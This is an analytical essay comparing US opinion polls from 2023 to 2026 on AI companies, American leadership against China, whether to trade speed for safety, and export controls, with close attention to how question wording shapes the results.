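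Early in 2026, Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The government then blacklisted Anthropic and signed a deal with OpenAI.

In the ranking that came out that May, Anthropic was 15th of 100 companies and OpenAI was 68th (Axios, 2026). Republicans scored OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, compared with a 1-point difference in 2024. Nvidia, Meta and X also had wider gaps between the parties. Anthropic's gap was 1 point, so at least by this measure, Republicans did not turn against the company for defying a Republican administration.

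Anthropic entered the ranking for the first time in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so there is no earlier score to show whether the dispute affected its position. Harris starts by asking the public which companies come to mind, and it did so in December 2025, before the dispute, so Anthropic was already prominent enough to make the list.

Between 23 March and 3 April 2026, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults to record spoken answers to its questions, then transcribed and sorted them. One question listed xAI, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir, Anthropic and Google, with the main product of each except Palantir, and asked whether people had strong feelings about any of them. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports that most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Several praised Anthropic for its stance on military use and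 surveillance. Palantir and xAI drew the most negative comments.

In a later question in its *Focus Poll*, Slingshot Strategies described the dispute and then asked respondents what they thought about AI in war. The firm says Anthropic's refusal won praise "across party lines". That may be true, but it gives no percentages, and all three admiring quotations it published come from Democrats. The firm also told respondents that Anthropic had refused to help with mass surveillance of Americans, which few people would defend when it is described that way.

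Opinion was more divided when the wording was milder. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed a probability sample of 1,397 adults in the same month, found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Americans split 45% to 44% on the military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes". Anthropic's position on weapons therefore probably had more supporters than opponents, while the response to its position on surveillance would depend on whose surveillance the pollster described.

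### Being liked and being trusted with AGI

People may admire a company without trusting it to judge its own work. In June 2026, a month after Anthropic came 15th for reputation, Verasight asked about a disagreement between the company and the government over a model, and which of them people trusted more to determine whether it was safe. Of those surveyed, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. Among those who took a side, about two in three preferred the government.

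The same respondents took a similar view of AI companies in general. Asked who should have the final say in safety disputes, 49% said the government and 15% said the companies. Only 9% thought the industry's proposals for regulation were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

This seems to conflict with the 2018 results, in which the federal government trailed technology companies by 15 points as a manager of AI, and with RAND's finding that the government had only moderate support. Verasight's answer options explain at least some of the difference. Respondents chose between the government and either one company or companies as a group, and could not pick universities, scientific bodies or partnerships. Many people who would have preferred a scientific body probably picked the government as their second choice.

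The closest evidence on trust in xAI is a poll question about its owner, Elon Musk. Slingshot Strategies quoted his warning that AI is more dangerous than nuclear warheads and asked respondents whether they trusted him to manage the risks. A majority did not. The poll also asked about an incident in which Grok produced sexualised images of women and children. That question comes first in the published list, and if respondents saw it first too, it may have lowered their trust in Musk. Opinions of Grok depended more on what people already thought of Musk than on the product.

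No pollster appears to have asked a sound sample of Americans which company should develop AGI first, and existing polls point to different likely winners. Google and OpenAI are better known, but Anthropic has a better reputation than OpenAI. The result would probably depend on how the pollster presented the choices. About half of voters don't recognise the name "Anthropic" and would have to guess, skip it or pick a name they knew. A sentence about the Pentagon dispute would give them a reason to choose it. Most people wouldn't recognise "xAI" either, while "Elon Musk's company" would divide opinion.

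## How much do Americans want the United States to lead, and to lead alone?

Few Americans can tell the AI companies apart, but nearly all will rate how important it is that the United States is ahead. RAND and Pew Research Center received similar answers but reported them differently. In 2025 RAND described the public's answer as "a resounding yes", and a year later Pew reported that 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important. Most of the difference comes from how each organisation added up the responses, rather than from a loss of interest.

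### How 72% and 43% can describe the same opinion

RAND asked how important it was that the United States "be the world leader in AI development and use", on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Among respondents, 37% gave a 10 and 72% gave at least a 6.

Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) included a similar question, but with five labelled answers. Of the respondents, 22% chose "extremely important", 21% "very", 34% "somewhat", 13% "not too" and 9% "not at all". The 43% combines the first two answers.

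RAND's 72% therefore includes people who were barely past the midpoint, while Pew's 43% leaves out the largest single group, the people who said "somewhat". Adding that group raises Pew's figure to 77%, and counting only the 9s and 10s lowers RAND's to 44%.

Gallup likewise found that 79% of respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness in technology. It interviewed 3,128 adults online in April and May 2025 (Uchida 2025, *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI*).

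| Survey | Strong answers only | Mild answers included |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 44% (9 or 10) | 72% (6 or more) |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | not reported | 79% (important) |
| Pew, June 2026 | 43% (extremely or very) | 77% (at least somewhat) |

The match between RAND and Pew is partly luck, since nobody knows whether a 9 out of 10 means the same as "very important". Counting the 8s as well would raise RAND's figure to 56%. People also tend to choose the ends of numbered scales, and in RAND's data five times as many people gave a 10 as gave a 9. That may be why 37% chose RAND's top answer and only 22% chose Pew's. Pew's phrase "if at all" made it a little easier to say that leadership doesn't matter. Given these differences, opinion could have shifted modestly in either direction between the two surveys without anyone being able to tell.

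All three surveys suggest that about three-quarters of Americans would like their country to lead, and that somewhat under half feel strongly about it.

### Leadership beside other goals

RAND went further and wrote that the public seems to agree that winning the race "should be a top national priority". But a rating of one goal can't show whether people rank it above others. In RAND's survey, 48% of respondents gave a 10 to the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems, compared with 37% for American leadership.

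In September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC asked Americans how important it was for the government to pursue several goals for AI. About eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also said so of limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China, the lowest share of the six.

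Competing with China rated about as high there as American leadership did in Pew's survey, so the other goals on the list don't seem to have lowered its rating. The comparison is inexact because competing is a weaker aim than leading, and a country can compete from second place. The list does change how the result comes across. Nearly half of Americans think it is highly important to compete with China, which sounds like a mandate on its own but a minor concern after the 80% for human control, and both descriptions are accurate.

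These are still importance questions, so respondents could rate all six goals as extremely important.

### Who cares most about leading

The surveys are more consistent on who wants the United States to lead than on how many people do. In the Pew Research Center survey, the share who called leadership extremely or very important rose with age, from 26% of adults under 30 to 37% of those aged 30 to 49, 51% of those aged 50 to 64 and 56% of those 65 and over. Adults under 30 were more likely to say it was not too important or not at all important (36%) than to call it extremely or very important.

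The other gaps were smaller. The figure was 54% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, against 34% among Democrats and Democratic leaners. It was 50% among men and 36% among women, and 50% among people with a bachelor's degree and 39% among those without one. RAND also found higher ratings among men and older people, and lower ratings among people who had not gone beyond high school. The two organisations used different scales and panels, so the pattern they share is probably real.

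RAND also found that people who said they were more familiar with AI applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars cared more about American leadership than others of the same sex, age group and education. They were not clearly more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concludes that many Americans want their country to lead because they see an opportunity in the technology, while their worry about a Chinese lead comes from a broader sense of rivalry with China.

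This is plausible, but the first half may have a simpler explanation, which is that people who are interested in AI think everything about it matters, including who leads. The second half has better support. Sargent and colleagues report a correlation of 0.56 between the two ratings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Squaring it gives 0.31, so differences in how much people fear a Chinese lead account for about a third of the differences in how much they value an American one. Many people must therefore care about one much more than the other.

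People also don't seem to act on the fear. RAND points out that the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in the Apple and Google stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults use TikTok.

The strength of the fear also depends on the question. When RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader, 38% gave a 10 and 72% gave at least a 6. A few months later, Verasight's *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race*, a poll of 1,509 adults, found much less alarm. Asked about "foreign nations winning the AI race", 16% were extremely concerned, 16% very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned and 30% not at all concerned, while 11% were unfamiliar with the topic.

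RAND asked people to imagine that China already led, so they only had to judge how bad that would be. Verasight asked how concerned people were at present, which also depends on how likely they think that outcome is. Someone who considers a Chinese lead disastrous but very unlikely could answer 10 in RAND's survey and "somewhat" in Verasight's. RAND's question also named China, and Verasight's scale had no option between "somewhat" and "not at all", so anyone who was a little concerned had to choose one of those.

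### Who do Americans think is ahead?

Pollsters disagree far more about the perceived leader. Pew and Public First both published results in the summer of 2026, and they point in opposite directions:

| Answer | Pew | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is ahead | 12% | 51% |
| China is ahead | 36% | 24% |
| About equal | 18% | no such answer reported |
| Not sure or don't know | 33% | 25% |

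Wilkins reports the Public First figures in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*. Public First's lack of a tie option is the obvious explanation for the difference from Pew's results, but it can't explain all of it. Even if all 18% who chose a tie in Pew's poll had picked the United States, and enough of the unsure had done the same to bring that group down to Public First's 25%, the United States would have had 38%, still 13 points below its share in Public First's poll. To make up those 13 points, about a third of the people who told Pew that China was ahead would have to change their answer.

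That is the most generous case. A fairer comparison excludes people in both polls who chose a tie or were unsure. Of those who named a country, 25% named the United States in Pew's survey and 68% did in Public First's.

Timing doesn't explain much of the difference between the Public First and Pew results. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reported the Public First results for Politico on 15 June, a week before Pew began its interviews. Sampling error doesn't explain the difference either. Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. If it divided them evenly, it surveyed about 1,200 per country, for a margin of error of roughly 3 points.

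The two organisations may have reached different kinds of people, but having more chatbot users, men or Republicans in the sample couldn't by itself explain the Public First result. Pew Research Center recruits its panel at random. If Public First used volunteers from online panels, as pollsters working in many countries usually do, its sample probably contained more people who are comfortable with technology. But only 16% of the AI chatbot users in Pew's survey put the United States ahead, while 36% chose China. Eighteen percent of men and 17% of Republicans put the United States ahead, and no group that Pew reports came close to 51%.

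The remaining possible explanations are the wording of the question and the questions asked before it. Pew asked which country was "more advanced" in developing AI. According to The Next Web, Public First asked about "AI capability and innovation", and one of the answers in Wilkins's article reads "China is leading". People might associate "leading" with famous companies, most of which are American, and "more advanced" with robots and factories. Public First also asked people whose AI models they trusted. If that question came first, Americans would have had ChatGPT and Gemini in mind when they reached this one. These are guesses, and each effect would have to change many people's answers to explain the difference. A survey experiment could test them cheaply.

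For now, Pew's figure of 12% is the better guide to how many Americans believe their country is ahead. Pew drew its sample at random, and Gallup got a similar result in 2025. Vigers and Lall report that 12% of Gallup's respondents thought the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI, 22% thought it was falling behind, 34% thought it was keeping pace and 32% were unsure. The matching 12% is something of a coincidence, because Gallup's question was partly about direction, and a country can be in front and still be losing ground. But both organisations let people choose a middle answer or say they weren't sure, and about half of Pew's respondents and two-thirds of Gallup's did.

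That makes "don't know" one of the more important results, and it is easy to misuse. Wilkins writes that nearly half of Public First's American respondents "were down on" their own country's AI capabilities, but half of those respondents had only said they didn't know.

Republicans' answers to Pew are also surprising because President Trump had said on 10 June, "We are leading China by a lot", as Dahlkamp reports. Less than three weeks later, 17% of Republicans told Pew that the United States was ahead and 30% said China was. Either most Republicans had not heard the president's claim or they did not believe it.

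In Pew Research Center's data, the groups most likely to say China is ahead care less about the United States leading. Among Democrats, 43% said China was more advanced and 34% called an American lead extremely or very important. Among Republicans, the figures were 30% and 54%. Women were more likely than men to say China was ahead (41% to 31%) and less likely to attach great importance to leading. These are group averages, and individuals within each group may differ, but a belief that the country is behind doesn't look like the main reason people want it to lead. Caring about winning may even make people slower to admit that they might be losing.

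Only 15% of Americans were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025), which covers the same Gallup survey. Yet 79% in that survey wanted their country to have more advanced AI than others. Semafor contrasts the 15% with 1965, when nearly half of Americans felt that their country was ahead of Russia in space. The comparison is a bit unfair, because it sets a forecast for ten years ahead against a judgement about the present, and there was only one rival in space. The 12% who thought the United States was moving ahead in AI would be a closer match, and that gap is even wider.

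### Does wanting to lead mean wanting to lead alone?

People can want the United States to be first and still want it to work with allies. Gallup asked how the country should develop its AI technology. Vigers and Lall report that 42% preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% preferred a smaller group of the closest allies, and 14% wanted the United States to work independently. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to choose the broad coalition (58% to 30%), but even among Republicans, only 19% wanted the country to work independently.

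A year later, in a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May 2026, 51% thought the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI and 49% thought it should act independently (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, six in ten Republicans favoured independence, and independents were evenly split.

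In the Gallup poll 14% wanted independence, compared with 49% in the Fox News poll. Part of the gap comes from people who had no view. About a quarter of Gallup's respondents picked none of its three approaches, whereas nearly everyone in the Fox News poll took a side. But even if that whole quarter had chosen independence, Gallup's figure would have been only about 39%.

The partners named in the questions probably matter more. Gallup specified allies and friendly countries, while Fox News, at least in Balara's account, mentioned only "other countries", which could include China. Gallup also asked about developing technology, whereas Balara presents the Fox News result as part of the debate on regulation. A voter might be happy to build AI with Britain and Japan and still object to foreigners having a say in American law. The polls are a year apart, so some of the gap could reflect a real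 change in opinion, but the differences in wording are large enough that they could explain it without one.

Republicans are keener than Democrats both for the United States to lead and for it to act alone, but the two views don't seem to go together across age groups. Adults aged 65 and over are more than twice as likely as those under 30 to tell Pew that leadership is extremely or very important. Yet in the Fox News poll, older voters favoured coordination by 54% to 45%, while voters under 30 were split 49% to 50%. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the poll shows no sign that older voters are keener for the country to act alone.

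RAND's data allow a more direct test, because the same people rated American leadership, rated their concern about China and chose whom they would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. In the statistical model that Sargent and colleagues used, people who valued American leadership more were likelier to choose *every* named option over "none of the above", including multinational partnerships and even foreign governments. That mainly shows that people who care about the race are readier to name someone. To see which way they lean, one has to compare two named options with each other, which means subtracting one set of the model's coefficients from the other. For the American government against a multinational partnership, the result is

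$$\ln\frac{P(\text{US government})}{P(\text{multinational partnership})} = \dots + 0.069\,L + 0.181\,C - 0.097\,M,$$

where $L$ is the importance of American leadership, $C$ is concern about Chinese leadership and $M$ is the importance of monitoring AI, with everything else held fixed.

Each extra point of concern about China raises the odds of choosing the American government over a multinational partnership by about 20% ($e^{0.181} \approx 1.20$). Each extra point of importance attached to American leadership raises them by about 7%, and each extra point for monitoring lowers them by about 9%. Someone who rates the concern about China at 10 has about 2.5 times the odds of preferring the American government as an otherwise identical person who rates it at 5. For the same five-point difference on American leadership, the ratio is only about 1.4. Sargent and colleagues report statistical significance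 only for comparisons with "none of the above", so the 7% in particular could be due to chance.

Fear of China seems to predict a preference for American institutions much more strongly than the wish for the United States to lead does, but it may not be the cause. Someone who distrusts foreign governments in general would probably both worry about China and prefer American institutions. Sargent and colleagues nevertheless suggest that tensions with China may have to ease before Americans will accept oversight by institutions outside the United States.

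That may be too pessimistic. Respondents rated the prospect of Chinese leadership before they were asked who should run advanced AI. If anything, this reminder should have increased support for the American government, yet more than half of those who named anyone still chose one of the two kinds of partnership. The label "multinational partnership" also doesn't specify who belongs to it or who is in charge. A respondent who gave American leadership a 10 could have been picturing an alliance led by the United States, and might have answered differently if China had been a member.

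## Would Americans accept falling behind China for the sake of safety?

Survey respondents can call American leadership important without saying what they would give up for it, but the political argument is about that tradeoff. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage. When pollsters ask about caution and competition separately, Americans tend to want both. In September 2026, CBS News found that people wanted AI development to slow down, yet most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The United States can do both only if it has time to spare or China slows down too. Pollsters have to make people choose between the two goals to find out which comes first.

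Headlines can make two separate opinions sound like a choice between them. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) covers a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations. More people supported guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology, but these were separate opinions, and many people could have held both.

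### When the price is slower progress

In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% of Americans chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules (Vigers and Lall). The other 11% were unsure.

The question is fairly balanced, since each option has a drawback. But "maintain" implies that the rules already exist, and "data security" probably appeals to many people who have never worried about dangerous AI. Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep. Among people who chose speed, 56% trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair decisions, compared with 30% of those who chose the rules. Some people may therefore have chosen speed because they saw little danger, rather than because they valued a national lead more than safety.

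In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, an even larger majority (86%) supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. Asked to choose between four speeds for American companies, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down for the same purpose. Only 14% favoured the current pace and 5% a faster one. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report on the poll, gives the full results.

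In the same report, 81% prioritized safety over staying ahead in innovation, only 5 points below the share who supported the standards. Since 69% called it important to keep competing with China, at least half of respondents must have held both views.

### When the price is a lead over China

In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, about eight in ten preferred a careful approach to AI development that would manage potential risks to the United States. Two in ten preferred to advance rapidly and stay ahead of countries like China.

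The AI Policy Institute had found something similar in 2023, in the YouGov poll that also asked about preventing superintelligence. According to Vox, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models can become, even at the risk of American companies falling behind China, and 14% disagreed. Vox also reports that five of the poll's questions included the argument that America should build powerful AI before China does, and that a majority rejected it each time.

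In *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, the AI Policy Institute's director, Daniel Colson, concluded that voters were not concerned about the United States falling behind China. That conclusion goes too far, because people can accept a risk and still worry about it. In RAND's later survey, most people rated a Chinese lead as a serious concern.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), from the polling firm Change Research, argues that voters want both safety and a lead over China, but that most choose safety when they can't have both. In April 2026, a majority of the firm's 2,702 respondents preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. Swartz gives no percentages, so the majority could be large or very small.

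The clearest result in the other direction is from Public First. Its report *What does the public think about AI?* (2024) came out in May 2024, so it is too old to describe opinion in late 2026. Respondents had to choose between two statements:

- The United States should stay at the technological frontier, developing new systems rapidly to make sure it has the most powerful ones in the world.
- The United States should put responsible development first, even at the cost of going slower and "letting other countries like China take the lead".

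More people chose staying at the frontier (43%) than responsibility (35%), and most or all of the remaining 22% said they didn't know. When the firm asked people to explain their choices, those who chose the frontier gave similar reasons, mostly about the danger of letting China or another country get ahead. Those who chose responsibility gave more varied reasons, from deepfakes to a general dislike of rushing. One Republican man agreed that China was a threat but thought the country could deal with China more easily than with out-of-control AI.

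A much newer poll also suggests that Americans won't always choose caution. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and potentially fall behind, to reduce that risk. Goddard doesn't give the exact split, but if half found it unacceptable, then at least 13% of all respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity and still found it unacceptable to slow down.

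### The wordings side by side

The table orders the questions roughly by how plainly they state that the United States could lose its lead by being cautious. Each result lists the percentage favoring caution first.

| Date | Sponsor or pollster, and sample | Choice | China named? | Loss of the lead stated? | Not sure or no answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2026 | Quinnipiac University, US adults | Require independent safety standards even if development slows, or don't | No | No | 5% | 86 to 9 |
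| Spring 2025 | Gallup, 3,128 adults | Keep safety and security rules even if slower, or go as fast as possible even with fewer rules | No | No | 11% | 80 to 9 |
| May 2026 | Fox News, 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public, or promote innovation | No | No | 1% | 80 to 19 |
| Sept 2026 | Quinnipiac University, US adults | Put safety ahead of staying in front on innovation, or don't | Not reported | Implied | Not reported | 81 for safety |
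| Dec 2025 | Fox News, 1,001 registered voters | Develop carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | Yes | Implied | Almost none | About 80 to 20 |
| June 2024 | AI Policy Institute, 1,040 Americans | Keep dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries, or be the first country with extremely powerful AI | No | Implied | Not reported | 75 for caution in both parties |
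| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters | Review advanced models for safety, or help American companies develop AI quickly | No, only "foreign competitors" | Implied | 12% | 69 to 19 |
| March 2025 | Change Research, 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules even if American companies become less competitive globally, or not | Not reported | For companies | Not reported | Majority for rules |
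| Sept 2023 | AI Policy Institute, 1,118 voters | Restrict the power of models despite the risk of companies falling behind China, or don't | Yes | As a risk, for companies | 19% | 67 to 14 |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters | Share safety standards with other countries, or don't | Yes | Critics warn of slower progress while China continues | 19% | 55 to 26 |
| April 2026 | Change Research, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if the lead potentially goes to China, or not | Yes | As a possibility | Not reported | Majority for rules |
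| Sept 2026 | Politico, US respondents | Slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk from AI, or don't | Not reported | As a possibility | Not reported | Split |
| May 2024 | Public First, US adults | Develop responsibly even if China takes the lead, or stay at the frontier | Yes | Yes | About 22% | 35 to 43 |

Some polls made it easier than others to avoid the choice, so these figures leave out people who took neither side. Of those who did, about 91% favored caution in Quinnipiac's question on standards, 90% in Gallup's, 81% in Fox News's question from May 2026, 83% in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll and only 45% in Public First's. Caution loses support when it means losing the lead, but the decline isn't smooth across the polls in the middle of the table.

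### Does it matter that the question names China?

Naming China doesn't seem to change the overall result. Gallup's question didn't mention China, and 80% of respondents favored caution. Fox News's question did mention it, and about the same share favored caution. Far fewer people favored speed in the Gallup poll, but 11% of its respondents were unsure, while almost everyone in the Fox News poll chose a side. If all of Gallup's unsure respondents had chosen speed, its result would also have been 80% to 20%.

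Balara reports that in a May 2026 Fox News poll, 80% of respondents chose protecting the public over promoting innovation. That matches the result of Fox News's December poll, even though the May question apparently didn't mention China.

Although those totals were similar, the age pattern reversed between May and December. In May, 88% of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public first, compared with 66% of those under 30. In December, under-30s leaned more towards careful development, while voters aged 65 and over were more likely to favour speed. Older Americans care more about the United States leading in AI, so mentioning China may push some of them towards speed. Younger voters may be less attracted to innovation when it is presented as a contest between countries. The samples for each age group are small, and the two questions differ in more than the mention of China. Still,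 a shift like this could change who is on each side without changing the total.

Only Public First's question makes China's lead the direct result of choosing caution. In the Fox News poll, staying ahead of China was a reason for going fast, but the careful option didn't include China overtaking the United States, so a respondent could easily choose caution and still hope to stay ahead.

Public First's wording also favored speed in other ways. Its option for speed offered the world's most powerful systems with no stated disadvantage, whereas Gallup told people that speed could mean fewer safety rules. Public First's alternative offered only "responsible" development, without saying what harm this would prevent. The AI Policy Institute's questions, by contrast, often mention bioweapons, cyberattacks or terrorists. These differences, rather than China, probably explain some of the gap between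 Public First and the other polls.

### The polls that don't fit

Respondents favored caution in both the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll and the Change Research poll of April 2026, even when told that the United States or its companies might fall behind China. The 2023 question made the loss sound milder because it mentioned only a risk to American companies. Many people would accept lower sales for Google and still not want China to have the most powerful AI in the world.

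Change Research's result is harder to explain away because its question mentioned the national lead. The word "potentially" left respondents some hope of keeping that lead, but Politico also asked about only potentially falling behind, and its respondents were split even though the question offered a bigger benefit, a lower risk of AI destroying humanity.

The two results may be closer than they sound. A "majority" could be 52% and a "split" could be 47% to 40%, which would leave little to explain. People may also see "stricter rules" as a smaller sacrifice than slowing down, since they can imagine rules that companies meet without losing much time.

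Public First polls for Politico, so the two results least favorable to caution may also come from the same firm. Its panel or the way it words questions could have contributed to them. Its American respondents in 2026 were much more likely than Pew Research Center's to think that their country was ahead in AI. If Public First's earlier respondents were equally confident, that could help explain why so few would give up their country's place at the frontier, since people who believe their country is ahead have more reason to protect its lead.

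More than one pollster has found that support for limits falls when a Chinese lead is mentioned. In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, support for limiting rapid development fell from 66% to 50% after respondents considered China becoming the world leader. That was still more than the 33% who favored rapid development.

On balance, most Americans will accept slower progress, and many will accept some risk to the country's lead. It is uncertain whether a majority would knowingly give up that lead to China. Percentages have been published for only one question that put the choice this bluntly, and 35% were in favour in 2024.

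### How far behind, and in what?

None of these questions specified how far behind the United States would fall or for how long. One respondent might imagine Chinese chatbots that are slightly better for a year, and another might imagine permanent Chinese military superiority. They could give the same answer even though they were weighing different outcomes against safety.

Respondents also disagree about which country is ahead now. In Pew's 2026 survey, 36% thought China was already more advanced. To them, a question about letting China take the lead describes something that has already happened. They might choose caution because the United States has no lead to lose, or speed because it needs to catch up.

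The questions were also about AI in general or advanced models, not AGI specifically. Some specialists worry that a short lead in AGI could become permanent, which would be a much greater loss than most of these polls described. Others fear losing control of AGI, which would be much worse than weak data security. Describing both dangers in full could move opinion either way, so 80% support for keeping today's safety rules isn't evidence that 80% would let China develop AGI first.

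### Republicans, Democrats and the price of caution

Republicans usually favour caution too, but by somewhat smaller margins than Democrats do. In Gallup's survey, 88% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 83% of Democrats, 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans favoured protecting the public.

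The parties differed more when the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between safety reviews and helping American companies develop AI quickly. Democrats preferred the reviews by 74% to 18%, and Republicans by 62% to 23%. The question's introduction mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors, which may have led some Republicans to choose speed. Another explanation is that the cautious option gave the federal government a more active role, which many Republicans dislike for reasons unrelated to China.

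ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) indirectly supports the idea that competition matters to Republicans. Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters in May 2026 for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards. Respondents chose between two quotations from members of the Trump administration. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wanted to "let the private sector cook", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised to keep things safe. Respondents preferred Bessent's position by 71% to 12%. Excluding those who were unsure, 86% chose safety, compared with 73% of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's question.

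However, ARI made the choice easy, because respondents could support safety without opposing the president, and neither quotation implied that safety would make the country lose its lead.

When pollsters did mention that the US might fall behind China, the partisan gap widened, as far as the published accounts show. Swartz describes "a clear partisan difference" in April 2026, although more Republicans still supported regulation than opposed it, even if it might let China take the lead. Goddard reports that Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise staying ahead. In Public First's poll, older, wealthier, better-educated and more right-wing people were also slightly keener on staying at the frontier, but about a third of people even in these groups chose responsible development.

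### Has opinion changed since 2023?

The increase from 67% in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll to 80% in Gallup's 2025 poll and 86% in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll is weak evidence that support for caution grew, because the polls also described a milder downside of caution. It went from American companies falling behind China to slower development. A different set of polls, starting with Fox News in December 2025 and ending with Politico in September 2026, would suggest that support fell.

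These comparisons are poor evidence of changes in opinion. In September 2026, one poll found that 81% put safety ahead of staying in front, while another found people split over slowing down and potentially falling behind. Opinion can't have changed that much within weeks, so most of the gap must come from differences between the polls.

Change Research's surveys from 2025 and 2026 are somewhat easier to compare because the same firm ran both. Both found majorities for stricter rules. Swartz reports majority support in every party in 2025, but for 2026 he says only that more Republicans were in favour than against. Republican support may have fallen, but the stated downside of stricter rules also changed, from less competitive companies in 2025 to a possible Chinese lead in 2026.

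The AI Policy Institute has also asked several times whether AI policy should prioritise keeping the technology from America's enemies or encouraging innovation. *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports that keeping powerful models from enemies won by 52% to 27% in January 2025. In June 2026 it won by 71% to 17%, but the institute had added "maintaining America's strategic advantage" to that option, which gave people who mainly wanted to stay ahead a reason to choose it too. Eight days later, a version without those words won by 67% to 21%, but it began with "protecting national security". The share who were unsure fell from 21% to 12%. Americans may well have become more security-minded about AI, but the changes in wording make it impossible to say by how much.

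### A third option is to hold China back

Another option for people who want both caution and a lead is to deny China the technology it needs. If that worked, the United States could take its time without being overtaken.

In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,228 people which approach they preferred for keeping a lead over China. Forty-five percent chose export controls and security requirements that would restrict China's progress, 25% chose subsidies and lighter regulation that would speed up American progress, and 30% were unsure. Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers, with 47% and 45% choosing restrictions.

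TIME reports that in an earlier poll, from June 2024, 50% of respondents wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop *any* country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing requirements. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. The first option was meant to stop China too, so the poll doesn't show whether the people who chose it would accept a Chinese lead.

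The AI Policy Institute has asked about export limits more consistently than about anything else in this debate. Its *AIPI Survey*, dated 3 May, almost certainly in 2024, asked whether exporting powerful AI models to China and other potential adversaries should be illegal. The institute repeated the question word for word in January 2025. Its *Export Control Toplines* (2026) adds results on three bills about chips and chipmaking equipment.

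| Date | Proposal | Support to oppose | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ban exports of powerful models to adversaries | 64 to 13 | 60% | 76% |
| June 2024 | Ban exports of powerful models to adversaries | 63 to 14 | 59% | 73% |
| January 2025 | Ban exports of powerful models to adversaries | 63 to 15 | 62% | 66% |
| June 2026 | Limit sharing AI software and hardware with adversaries | 64 to 16 | 61% | 72% |
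| June 2026 | Chip Security Act: exporters must add checks and report signs of diversion | 60 to 15 | 57% | 68% |
| June 2026 | MATCH Act: companies in allied countries must follow American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China | 63 to 14 | 59% | 77% |
| June 2026 | AI OVERWATCH Act: more congressional oversight of chip exports to countries of concern | 66 to 13 | 63% | 72% |

The overall figures barely changed in two years, even though the June 2026 question was worded differently and also covered hardware. The gap between the parties narrowed in January 2025 and then widened again, but much of this could be chance because each party's figure comes from only a few hundred people.

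The institute's own views don't fully explain this support. In Public First's 2024 poll, in which people preferred the frontier to responsible development, 64% wanted to ban exports of advanced AI technology to hostile governments. Holding China back therefore appeals to many people who wouldn't slow down AI development at home, as well as to those who would.

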